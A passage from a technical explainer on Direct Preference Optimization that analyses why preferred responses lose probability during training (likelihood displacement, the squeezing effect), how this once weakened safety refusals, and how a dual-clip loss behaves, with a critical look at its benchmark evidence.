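This score has the same form as the condition for the preferred response's probability to fall in a DPO step, s_w·s_l − |s_w|² > 0, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. Its derivation treats hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one directly, and it sets to 1 a group of coefficients that lie between −2 and 2 and are mostly positive in practice. With these simplifications, computing the score takes only one pass of the model over the data and no gradients.

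Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, by this score. They took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores always had a larger fall in the preferred responses' probability, for every model they tested. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred responses gained probability. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the fall, and neither did the similarity of the two responses' final hidden embeddings.

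These results do not contradict the GPT-2 test. Shared text can give two responses similar embeddings, but responses with few words in common can have them too. Length also matters because, for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between the hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms to H_w·H_l. In high-scoring pairs, the dispreferred response was often longer than the preferred one. One limitation is that each group contained only pairs with similar scores, whereas ordinary training mixes high- and low-scoring pairs.

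### Displacement with a single token

Razin and colleagues observed DPO lowering the preferred token's probability, which the one-token calculation above implies cannot happen. They fine-tuned three models to answer whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

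| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and "Yes" with a leading space |

The difference is that Yuan and colleagues held the hidden embedding fixed, while full training changes it. The logit of a token z is the inner product of the hidden embedding and the token's unembedding vector, W_z. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding along W_w − W_l, which changes the logit of z in proportion to W_z·(W_w − W_l).

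Suppose, as a simplification, that unembeddings have one dimension, with "No" at 2, "Never" at 3 and "Yes" at −2. The step then moves the hidden embedding in the direction 2 − 3 = −1, which changes the logit of "No" by −2, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +2. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, but only the logit of "Yes" rises. When two responses have similar meanings, subtracting their vectors cancels most of what they share, and the remainder can point towards an answer with the opposite meaning.

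Researchers had previously attributed displacement to long responses, the mix of many training examples or prior supervised fine-tuning. These runs used one prompt and one token per response, and Razin and colleagues found similar falls in base models without supervised fine-tuning. So none of these factors is necessary for displacement, although each may make it worse.

### The squeezing effect

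When both responses lose probability, other responses must gain it. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains where it goes by analysing the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials.

Consider one position in the dispreferred response, where training pushes down the token y. A gradient step that lowers log p_y changes the logits as follows, where a is a positive step size:

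- the logit of y falls by a(1 − p_y)
- the logit of every other token i rises by a × p_i

The most likely of the other tokens gets the largest logit increase. The softmax then divides by a new sum, and if that sum has grown, tokens whose logits barely rose lose probability. The table shows this for a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, with a = 1.

| Starting probabilities of A, B, C and D | Token pushed down | New probabilities |
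|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | D | 0.297, 0.297, 0.297, 0.109 |
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.02, 0.01 | A | 0.885, 0.082, 0.022, 0.011 |
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.02, 0.01 | D | 0.957, 0.032, 0.009, 0.002 |

In the first two rows, the probability lost by the target spreads over all the other tokens. In the last row, the target starts with almost no probability and loses only 0.008, but A gains 0.057, mostly from B and C, which training did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the target always loses probability and that the most likely other token always gains it. The remaining tokens only tend to lose probability, and this tendency strengthens as the distribution becomes more peaked and the target less likely. In a simulation with 50 classes, they pushed down a class with a probability of about 10⁻⁵. The most likely class gained probability, and all the others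 lost it, including three that had been fairly likely.

This explains why the origin of the responses matters. Pairs are on-policy if the model in training wrote both responses, and off-policy if they came from people or other models. An off-policy dispreferred response often contains tokens to which the policy already gives very low probability, as in the last row of the table. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that process images and text. It attributes the squeeze to "easy negatives", dispreferred answers that the model already separates from the preferred ones. In its account, DPO's shared weight often does not shrink enough on these pairs to stop the loss from pushing the dispreferred answers down further.

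The proof covers only the downward push, and the upward push on the preferred response can cancel the squeeze. If B is the preferred token and D the dispreferred one in the same context, the terms a × p_i from the two pushes cancel, so the logit of B rises by 1, that of D falls by 1, and those of A and C don't change. Starting from the peaked distribution, B's probability grows from 0.07 to 0.17. The terms cancel exactly only when the contexts are identical, and the contexts of the two responses differ after their first differing token. Ren and Sutherland leave to future work how the two pushes interact when the contexts differ.

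The squeezing effect is only one cause of likelihood displacement. In the one-token runs on "No" and "Never", the upward push on the preferred token and the downward push on the dispreferred one acted in the same context, so the squeeze in the logits cancelled. The preferred token still lost probability because the hidden embedding moved. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as the same thing, and traces them to downward pushes that make the gap between predicted and target probabilities grow fastest in directions where the loss curves most sharply.

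A decoupled loss also causes squeezing if it keeps lowering the probability of an unlikely response, because the effect on the softmax is the same. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that does not use preference pairs, and derives a score for finding harmful tokens before each update.

### Measurements in language models

To find where the missing probability went, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs. They tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of text, including both responses, rephrasings of each and unrelated sentences. During DPO, all of these log-probabilities eventually fell. The preferred response's fell more slowly than those of its rephrasings, which fell more slowly than those of the dispreferred response's rephrasings. The upward push on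 the preferred response and the downward push on the dispreferred one therefore did affect similar text, as expected.

At each position in the preferred response, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the training data), so the distributions became much more peaked, as the squeezing effect predicts. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses less, from −130 to −90. The rise in the sum does not identify a particular response that became more likely, because each top token follows the preferred response's text rather than the previous top token. Ren and Sutherland suggest that such peaked distributions could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

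They then tested the explanation by making the dispreferred response more likely before DPO, which should help if squeezing is worst when that response is unlikely. They fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B on both responses of each pair and then ran DPO as usual. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared the resulting responses with those of a model fine-tuned on preferred responses only.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate according to GPT-3.5-Turbo | Win rate according to Claude 3 Haiku |
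|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The additional fine-tuning on worse responses made the model slightly worse before DPO. After DPO, the model was ahead according to both judges, and other responses lost probability more slowly. This is better evidence than a correlation between falling probabilities and poor outputs, because the change targeted the proposed cause. But the extra fine-tuning may also have helped in other ways, because it doubled the number of example responses the model saw before DPO.

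Yan and colleagues examined the same question with a toy model, a small network that assigns probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts. Two of the responses never appeared in the preference data. The preferred responses gained probability at first, but with longer training they lost it and the two unseen responses gained. The effect was mildest when both responses in each pair started out likely, as they would in on-policy data. They call these the "3D-properties": a drastic drop in the dispreferred response's probability, degradation into merely suppressing that response, and dispersion of probability to unseen responses. The toy model exaggerates these effects because they trained it on the same few pairs for up to 2,000 epochs. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also reports that probability shifts towards responses outside the data, which must happen whenever the combined probability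 of the preferred and dispreferred responses falls.

In a test on mathematics problems, Yan and colleagues trained two Baichuan2 models on preference pairs from different sources. The external preferred responses were the dataset's solutions, and an older model wrote the external dispreferred responses. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the table shows the share that received full marks.

| Source of preferred and dispreferred responses | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
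|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Model, model | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| External, model | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Model, external | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| External, external | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Pairs from the model itself worked best at both sizes. For the 13B model, external dispreferred responses did the most harm, as the squeezing effect would suggest. The 33B model does not fit this pattern, because fully external pairs came second. External responses also differ from the model's own in quality and style, so these results do not isolate the effect of low starting probabilities.

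### How preference training weakened refusals

The clearest case of harm occurred even though the training data were on-policy. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models from 2024, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model marked each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them.

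DPO on these pairs reduced the share of training prompts that the models refused, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts held out from training. These runs had no helpfulness objective, so the trade-off between safety and helpfulness that is common in safety training does not explain the fall.

Both models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of prompts both responses were refusals. Training therefore pushed down one refusal in favour of another, much as it had pushed down "Never" in favour of "No", which shifted probability to responses that complied. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant responses generally had higher length-normalised CHES scores than pairs with one of each, and training on either of these two kinds alone also reduced refusals.

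When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term for the preferred response also prevented the fall in refusals, though it raised them less than filtering did. Training on a separate set of responses, which came from a variety of models and were labelled by human raters, caused no displacement. DPO can therefore teach refusal if the two responses differ clearly in the respect that matters.

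The experiment shows that displacement can make training have the opposite of its intended effect, but not how often this happens. Its setting made harm unusually likely, because a model that moves away from one refusal can do little except refuse in another way or comply. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards, so the size of the effect in current systems is uncertain.

### Reasons to expect a fall

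Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that the preferred responses should become less likely under DPO. For any policy π, averaging the implicit reward over responses sampled from the reference model gives

average of β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The KL divergence is positive unless the two models are identical, so any change in the policy makes this average negative. Developers commonly fine-tune on the preferred responses before DPO and use the result as the reference model. If that model's outputs have the same distribution as the preferred responses, the average implicit reward of the preferred responses must also fall. In runs with Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR, the implicit rewards of both responses fell when fine-tuning came first. Without fine-tuning, the rewards showed no clear trend, and those of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

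The identity is exact, but the conclusion depends on how closely the preferred responses resemble samples from the reference model. In the earlier example, the three responses had reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and log-ratios under the best policy of 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. The average log-ratio over reference samples is −0.25, although the best response gains probability. If the reference model generates pairs of responses and the Bradley–Terry model labels them, the average log-ratio is almost exactly zero for the preferred responses and −0.50 for the dispreferred ones. The preferred average therefore must fall only if the reference model already matches the preferred responses, not merely because it produced both candidates.

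The identity also doesn't show which responses gain probability. Rafailov and colleagues warn that the model could overfit when DPO lowers the likelihood of all the data and raises that of responses outside it.

Asadi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *C2-DPO*, attribute the fall to the objective that DPO optimises, not to a failure of the training procedure. They show that the DPO loss can also be derived from a problem in which the KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, whereas the penalty in RLHF covers all possible responses. They prove that the optimal policy for this problem tends to lower the probability of both responses in a pair.

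An earlier version of the work, *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025), made only the weaker claim that the loss allows both probabilities to fall, because it constrains their ratio but not either one by itself.

An expected fall can still be undesirable. If DPO corresponds to a problem with a narrower penalty than RLHF's, it loses some of the protection against drift that RLHF's penalty was meant to provide. Asadi and colleagues also conclude this, and propose constraints on how much probability the pair can lose.

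### When is a fall the right result?

Under the exact solution of the RLHF objective, a response gains probability only if its reward is above β log Z(x), the threshold for that prompt. We can use this threshold to judge whether each response in a pair should rise or fall. In the example with three responses, the rewards are 1, 0 and −1 and the threshold is 0.55. In a pair with rewards 1 and 0, the preferred response should rise and the other should fall. In a pair with rewards 0 and −1, both should fall. The reward gap is 1 in both pairs, so the preference labels alone cannot distinguish them.

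Whether a fall in the preferred response's probability is a fault therefore depends on how good that response is compared with the model's other likely outputs. Yuan and colleagues say the probability should not fall when a stronger model wrote the response as an example for a smaller one, or when the response is a human demonstration, such as a worked solution in mathematics or code. For pairs that a model generated partway through its own training, they consider the ideal behaviour unclear. The preferred response in such a pair may be only the better of two poor attempts.

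Sometimes both responses are good. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, gives an example in which a reward model scores them 0.95 and 0.91 out of 1. Sharply lowering the second response's probability makes little sense when it is nearly as good as the first. Lan reports that after standard preference training, the model's outputs for this kind of prompt became long-winded and earned low rewards. This is only one example, but it resembles the pairs of two refusals, where the label also exaggerated a small difference.

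Even when the preferred response is good, the size of the fall in its probability is a poor measure of harm. In Razin and colleagues' runs with one-token responses, Llama-3-8B's probability for the preferred response "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants of the same word became more likely. Gemma-2B's probability for "No" fell much less, from 0.65 to 0.44, but words for "yes" became more likely. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves how well models follow general instructions, which suggests that the fall may often be harmless in that setting.

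The comparisons by Ren and Sutherland partly support this. After four epochs of ordinary DPO, Qwen1.5-1.8B beat its fine-tuned starting point in 67% of comparisons with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and 64% with Claude 3 Haiku, although the preferred responses had become less likely. More training did not help. In the runs that began with fine-tuning on both responses, the model after four epochs beat the one after six in 63% and 53% of comparisons, respectively. These figures may understate the harm, because Ren and Sutherland left out responses that had degenerated into repetition.

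The downward push on dispreferred responses may also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* measures separately how DPO's upward and downward pushes moved the model towards the responses it gave after training. On prompts like those in training, the upward push accounted for most of this movement and the downward push had no clear effect. On unfamiliar kinds of prompts, the downward push at first moved the model away from its final responses, but later in training it helped move the model towards them. Weakening the downward push to keep the preferred response's probability from falling could therefore also change how the model behaves on prompts unlike those in the preference data.

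## What changes when each response's reward is clipped separately?

Clipping each reward separately lets a loss stop pushing one response while it keeps pushing the other. The dual-clip loss does this with a fixed threshold for each response. At first it moves the model in the same direction as DPO, so the preferred response can still lose probability. Once the dispreferred response's reward falls past its threshold, the loss only pushes up the preferred response, whose probability can then recover. This also raises the dispreferred response's probability when the two responses' gradients overlap, so the margin can shrink, which never happens with a small DPO step on a single pair. The dual-clip loss scored somewhat better than DPO in the only published comparison, which is weak evidence.

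### The loss and its incentives

Chen, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *TSO*, introduced the loss as part of a larger training procedure at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. In their DPO runs, the implicit reward of the preferred responses fell, and they blamed the coupling between the two responses. For each pair, they replaced the DPO loss with

L = max(0, γ_w − r_w) + max(0, γ_l + r_l)

Here γ_w and γ_l are positive constants that the developer chooses before training. The first term shrinks as the preferred response's reward rises, and reaches zero at r_w = γ_w. The second shrinks as the dispreferred response's reward drops, and reaches zero at r_l = −γ_l. (The reinforcement learning method PPO has an unrelated "dual-clipping", which NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* describes as an extra upper bound on a probability ratio when advantages are negative.)

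One nat of log-probability changes an implicit reward by β, so the incentives are

d_w = β if r_w < γ_w, and 0 otherwise

d_l = β if r_l > −γ_l, and 0 otherwise

Each incentive is either fully on or fully off, which leaves four possible states:

| Preferred term | Dispreferred term | d_w and d_l | What the step does |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | β and β | moves in DPO's direction |
| on | off | β and 0 | fine-tunes on the preferred response alone |
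| off | on | 0 and β | only pushes the dispreferred response down |
| off | off | 0 and 0 | nothing |

Training starts with both rewards at zero, so both terms of the dual-clip loss are on. The loss then equals γ_w + γ_l − (r_w − r_l), which depends on the two responses only through the margin r_w − r_l. It therefore acts as a coupled loss until one term switches off, even though it is a sum of separate terms and so decoupled by definition. While both terms are on, the incentive ratio is 1 and the preferred response loses probability if the gradient overlap is larger than |s_w|², as in DPO.

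The size of the push does differ from DPO's, because DPO's shared weight shrinks as the margin grows, whereas the dual-clip incentives stay at β. The table compares the two with the sigmoid-based decoupled loss from earlier, −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l), for β = 0.1 and a dispreferred threshold at −100 nats. In each row after the first, the dispreferred response has lost four times as many nats as the preferred one, as in a DPO step in the running example.

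| Change in log-probability, preferred and dispreferred (nats) | DPO: d_w and d_l | Sigmoid decoupled loss: d_w and d_l | Dual-clip loss: d_w and d_l |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.050 each | 0.050 and 0.050 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| −2.5 and −10 | 0.032 each | 0.056 and 0.027 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| −10 and −40 | 0.005 each | 0.073 and 0.002 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| −25 and −100 | 0.00006 each | 0.092 and 0.000005 | 0.1 and 0 |

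The sigmoid loss starts to favour the preferred response almost at once, while the dual-clip loss favours neither response until the threshold, when DPO has practically stopped. Between those points, the dual-clip loss pushes the dispreferred response down much harder than DPO does. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing DPO's fading weight can make a model degenerate, so the dual-clip loss relies on its thresholds to stop the push before that happens.

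Chen, Yi and colleagues regard the fading as a weakness of DPO. In their DPO run, the sigmoid part of the weight fell from 0.5 to nearly zero in the first third of training, and they infer that the model learns little from the data it sees afterwards. Their optimiser, Adam, weakens this argument, because it divides each parameter's step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. With their settings, this average covers roughly the last twenty steps, so a slow decline that affected every pair equally would largely cancel out. Differences in weight between pairs would remain, because DPO still gives more weight to wrongly ranked pairs, while the dual-clip loss gives every unclipped pair the same weight.

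### At the dispreferred threshold

In the running example, |s_w|² is 4, |s_l|² is 9 and the overlap is 5. Let C stand for ηβ and equal 0.01, as before. While both terms are on, each step changes the preferred response by −0.01 nats and the dispreferred one by −0.04. When the dispreferred term switches off, the changes become

Δz_w ≈ C|s_w|² = +0.04

Δz_l ≈ C s_w·s_l = +0.05

The preferred response now gains probability, but the overlap makes the dispreferred one gain even more. The dispreferred response soon rises back above its threshold, which switches its term on again. The table shows nine steps of this, starting with the dispreferred response 0.01 nats above the threshold. The term counts as off when the response is exactly at the threshold.

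| Step | Dispreferred response relative to threshold (nats) | Dispreferred term | Change in preferred response (nats) | Running total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.01 | on | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 2 | −0.03 | off | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| 3 | +0.02 | on | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| 4 | −0.02 | off | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| 5 | +0.03 | on | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| 6 | −0.01 | off | +0.04 | +0.09 |
| 7 | +0.04 | on | −0.01 | +0.08 |
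| 8 | 0.00 | off | +0.04 | +0.12 |
| 9 | +0.05 | on | −0.01 | +0.11 |

After the ninth step, the dispreferred response is back at +0.01 and the cycle repeats. The dispreferred term was active in five of the nine steps, and the preferred response gained 0.11 nats, or about 0.012 per step.

To get the general result, let f be the fraction of steps with the dispreferred term on. The dispreferred response stays near its threshold only if its average change is zero, so s_w·s_l = f|s_l|². This gives f = s_w·s_l/|s_l|², which is 5/9 here. Substituting f into the average change in the preferred response gives

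average Δz_w ≈ C(|s_w|² − f s_w·s_l) = C|s_w|²(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is again the cosine between the two gradients. In the example, where ρ is 5/6, the formula gives 0.01 × 4 × 11/36 = 0.012.

The switching removes the part of s_w that points along s_l. The remaining part is at right angles to s_l, so moving along it leaves the dispreferred response's probability unchanged. Less of s_w remains when the two gradients are closer to parallel, so clipping helps least with nearly parallel pairs. With the same gradient lengths, the preferred response would gain 0.03 nats per step at a cosine of 0.5, but only 0.004 at 0.95 and 0.0008 at 0.99.

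In the example, the disentanglement band of Chen, Wu and colleagues runs from 1.25 to 1.8. The dual-clip loss's ratio d_w/d_l is outside the band at every step, because it is 1 when both terms are on and infinite when the dispreferred term is off. Averaged over the cycle, however, d_w is β and d_l is 5/9 of β, which gives a ratio of 1.8, the band's upper limit.

This is a first-order calculation for one pair with fixed gradients. In practice the gradients change, and a pair is rarely trained on often enough to go through such a cycle. Chen, Yi and colleagues used batches of 256 pairs and two passes through the data. With 10,000 pairs, that makes about 78 steps, and each pair contributes directly to only two of them. The calculation is better read as describing many similar pairs trained together, some with the dispreferred term on and others with it off.

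The switch also requires the dispreferred response to fall. In pairs where DPO raises both responses, the dispreferred one moves away from its threshold, so its term stays active and the dual-clip loss keeps raising both.

### Why the margin can shrink

Yuan and colleagues' formulas guarantee that a small DPO step on one pair never reduces its margin, because the two incentives are equal. For arbitrary incentives, Chen, Wu and colleagues derive the change in the margin as

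Δ(z_w − z_l) ≈ η( d_w|s_w|² + d_l|s_l|² − (d_w + d_l) s_w·s_l )

With the dispreferred term off, d_l is zero and the margin changes by ηβ(|s_w|² − s_w·s_l), so it shrinks whenever the overlap s_w·s_l is larger than |s_w|². Up to a positive factor, this expression is also the change in the preferred response's log-probability under DPO. So if DPO would lower that log-probability for a pair, a step with the dispreferred term clipped shrinks the pair's margin. In the running example, the margin shrinks by 0.01 nats.

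The loss still puts a floor under the margin. Rearranging its definition gives

r_w − r_l = γ_w + γ_l − L + (distance past the thresholds)

The last quantity is the amount by which r_w exceeds γ_w plus the amount by which r_l lies below −γ_l. It is never negative, so the margin is at least γ_w + γ_l − L. With γ_w = 20 and γ_l = 10, for example, the loss starts at 30, and any pair whose loss has fallen to 25 has a margin of at least 5. The margin can shrink while the loss falls only if a reward that is past its threshold moves back toward it, such as when r_l has fallen below −γ_l and then rises.

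At the threshold, the margin still grows on average, because the preferred response's log-probability rises while the dispreferred response's stays constant. In the example, it grows by 0.11 nats over nine steps, compared with 0.27 over nine steps with both terms active. A hinge loss on the margin would remove the gradient on both responses at once, so it could not let the preferred response recover alone.

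### Where the thresholds lie

Chen, Yi and colleagues set β to 0.1 and the thresholds γ_w and γ_l to 20 and 10. Dividing the thresholds by β converts them to differences in log-probability from the reference model. The preferred term switches off when the response's log-probability is 200 nats above the reference model's, and the dispreferred term switches off when it is 100 nats below, which makes the response about 10⁴³ times less likely than under the reference model.

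A preferred response can rarely reach the threshold of 200 nats, because a log-probability cannot rise above zero. If the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5, a response of 200 tokens has a log-probability of −139 and could never gain 200 nats. A response of 400 tokens starts at −277 and could reach the threshold only if the average token probability rose to about 0.82, at which point the model would have nearly memorised the response. With these settings, the first term is in effect the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss multiplied by β, plus a constant. The dual-clip loss is then supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses plus a downward push on the dispreferred ones that ends at −100 nats.

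The dispreferred threshold is easier to reach but still far away, at a total drop of 100 nats. It applies to the whole response, so a longer response reaches it with a smaller drop per token. A 1,000-token response has to lose 0.1 nats per token, which lowers each token's probability by about 10%. A 100-token response has to lose 1 nat per token, which lowers each probability by about 63%. Two equally bad answers of different lengths can therefore receive very different amounts of suppression per token.

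In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured how ordinary DPO changed Pythia-410M's log-probabilities on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. They fell by an average of 26 nats for dispreferred responses and 12 nats for preferred ones. A threshold of −100 nats would not yet have acted on a typical pair, even though the preferred responses had already become much less likely. The dual-clip loss would probably have lowered the log-probability of the dispreferred responses by more than 26 nats, since its weight does not fade, but the preferred responses might then have fallen further too.

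In the running example, the position of the threshold affects how far the preferred response's log-probability falls. While both terms are on, the preferred response loses one nat for every four that the dispreferred response loses. The table shows how much log-probability the preferred response has lost when the dispreferred term first switches off, and the number of steps until it returns to its starting value.

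| γ_l | Dispreferred threshold (nats) | Preferred response at that point (nats) | Steps until the preferred response has recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −10 | −2.5 | 455 |
| 5 | −50 | −12.5 | 2,273 |
| 10 | −100 | −25 | 4,545 |

The number of steps depends on the arbitrary value of C, and gradients would not stay fixed for so long, but the proportions are informative. With γ_l at 10, the preferred response becomes less likely for more than half of the steps, and training that ends earlier leaves it less likely than before. With γ_l at zero, the preferred response becomes more likely from the start, but the loss only keeps the dispreferred response from becoming more likely than it was under the reference model. A developer who wants to make the dispreferred response much less likely has to accept a longer initial fall in the preferred response's likelihood.

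### What the reward curves show

In the runs by Chen, Yi and colleagues, the dual-clip loss produced implicit rewards much like DPO's early in training. In the middle and later stages, the preferred responses' reward generally rose while the dispreferred responses' reward fell, whereas under DPO the preferred reward fell. They attribute the change to the dispreferred terms reaching their threshold, which happens sooner because γ_l is smaller than γ_w.

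The first-order formulas predict the rise in the preferred reward but not the continued decline in the dispreferred reward. If the overlap is positive, a dispreferred response's reward should stay constant or rise once its term is clipped. The most likely explanation is that the curves average over many pairs. In some pairs the dispreferred term would still have been active, and lowering the rewards of those responses would also have lowered the rewards of similar responses in clipped pairs. The overlap may also have been small for many pairs, since the two responses came from different sources.

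Raising γ_l generally lowered the final rewards of both responses and widened the margin, which eventually exceeded DPO's. This agrees with the calculation above, in which a more distant threshold prolongs the phase where the dispreferred response pulls the preferred one down. Choosing γ_l therefore involves a trade-off between widening the margin and limiting the fall in the preferred response's reward. Chen, Yi and colleagues report how γ_l affects the rewards but not benchmark scores, so we can't tell from their results whether a high or low value produces better answers.

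Another experiment by Chen, Yi and colleagues suggests that the source of the dispreferred responses matters even with clipping. They ran one round of their full procedure, which includes the dual-clip loss, eight times, each time taking the dispreferred responses from a different model. The model scored 3.87 on a five-point in-house benchmark before training. Seven of the runs raised this to between 4.05 and 4.12, but the run that took its dispreferred responses from the model being trained scored 3.90. They call this "reverse alignment", although the score still rose slightly, and suggest that training pushed the model away from all of its own answers. A threshold of −100 nats does little to prevent this, because the loss can make an answer the model would normally give extremely unlikely before clipping stops the push.

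The result contrasts with the mathematics experiment by Yan and colleagues, in which pairs worked best when the model generated both responses. Here, the preferred responses came from people and a larger model. When every preferred response comes from elsewhere and every dispreferred one from the model itself, training can widen the margin by moving the model away from its whole writing style.

### Benchmark results

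To compare the two losses, Chen, Yi and colleagues trained a 66-billion-parameter model on 10,000 pairs, once with each loss. They say such pairs come from a dataset in which a human answer is preferred over one from their newest 175-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 models judged the results on four benchmarks. AlignBench, which is in Chinese, and MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversations, use a scale from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often the judge prefers the model's answer to an earlier GPT-4 model's.

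| Training | AlignBench | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.08 | 6.99 | 17.51% | 15.40% |
| DPO | 6.36 | 7.44 | 25.74% | 20.91% |
| Dual-clip loss | 6.39 | 7.55 | 28.87% | 23.65% |

The dual-clip loss scored higher on all four measures, by 0.03, 0.11, 3.13 points and 2.74 points. Either kind of preference training produced most of the improvement over the untrained model.

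These differences are hard to tell from noise. Chen, Yi and colleagues report one run per loss, with the random seed fixed at 43, so the variation between runs is unknown. Arena-Hard has 500 questions. If each were an independent win or loss, the standard error of the difference between two scores would be about 2.6 points, nearly the size of the gain. Using the same questions for both models should reduce that error, but sampling the answers at a temperature of 0.7 adds randomness. On AlignBench, the untrained model scores 6.08 in most of their tables and 6.21 in another, a gap more than four times the advantage of the dual-clip loss.

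The DPO baseline labeled as trained on 10,000 pairs has the same scores on all four benchmarks as a DPO baseline labeled as trained on 30,000 pairs in a different table. Two separate runs are unlikely to match to the last digit, so one of the labels is probably wrong. If the scores come from training on 30,000 pairs, the dual-clip loss did better with a third of the data, but the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the loss.

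The second table contains a possible substitute, the first stage of a method in which Chen, Yi and colleagues split the 30,000 pairs into three mini-batches of 10,000 and replaced the reference model with the current policy after each one. That first stage is therefore ordinary DPO on 10,000 pairs, though not necessarily the same ones.

| Training | AlignBench | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
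|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, after one mini-batch | 6.23 | 7.60 | 26.00% | 21.59% |
| DPO, after two | 6.42 | 7.38 | 28.52% | 21.45% |
| DPO, after three | 6.40 | 7.54 | 26.89% | 22.27% |
| Dual-clip loss, 10,000 pairs | 6.39 | 7.55 | 28.87% | 23.65% |

Compared with DPO after one mini-batch, the dual-clip loss still scores higher on three benchmarks but slightly lower on MT-Bench. DPO's scores also change between stages by about as much as the claimed gains. Its AlpacaEval 2 score, for instance, rises by 2.5 points and then falls by 1.6. The strongest evidence for the dual-clip loss is on Arena-Hard, where it beats DPO at all three stages.

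Even if the gains are real, they may not come from separating the two responses. Both runs used the same learning rate, but the dual-clip loss has a weight that starts at twice DPO's and does not shrink during training. Replacing the reference model also restores DPO's weight, because it resets the margin to zero. The second stage of that method, with twice as much data, came within 0.4 points of the dual-clip loss on AlpacaEval 2. Chen, Yi and colleagues do not report a run with the unclipped loss, which is the negative margin and would show how much the steady weight contributes. They also do not report a run that adds a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO, which would be a useful control because the late phase of the dual-clip loss consists largely of fine-tuning on human answers.

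The data may also have favoured clipping. The dispreferred responses in this comparison appear to be answers from the 175-billion-parameter model, which serve as preferred responses in the rest of the procedure, so many of them were probably good. A clipped loss eventually stops lowering the probability of dispreferred responses, which helps when they are good but might help less if they were plainly bad.

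The much larger gains that *TSO* reports for its full procedure are weak evidence about the loss, because the procedure also collects responses from models of several sizes and versions, corrects the model's own ratings with human and AI feedback, and updates the reference model as it goes. After three rounds, the 66-billion-parameter model scored 6.96 on AlignBench, 7.55 on MT-Bench, 29.47% on AlpacaEval 2 and 30.80% on Arena-Hard. Chen, Yi and colleagues credit the diversity of the responses for the improvement. The effects of the components are also not simply additive, since after its first round the full procedure scored 21.65% on AlpacaEval 2, well below the 28.87% that the dual-clip loss scored on the simpler dataset.

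No one appears to have published a replication of the dual-clip loss or used it since. Chen, Wu and colleagues do not include it in their list of the incentives of thirteen coupled and decoupled losses.

### Evidence from related methods

Mouiche and Bahi provide the closest later test of the underlying idea, that the push on the dispreferred response should weaken once it has done its work. Their method, Gate-DPO, keeps the DPO loss but multiplies the dispreferred response's reward by a gate g between 0 and 1:

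L = −log σ(r_w − g × r_l), with g = σ(α(s − τ))

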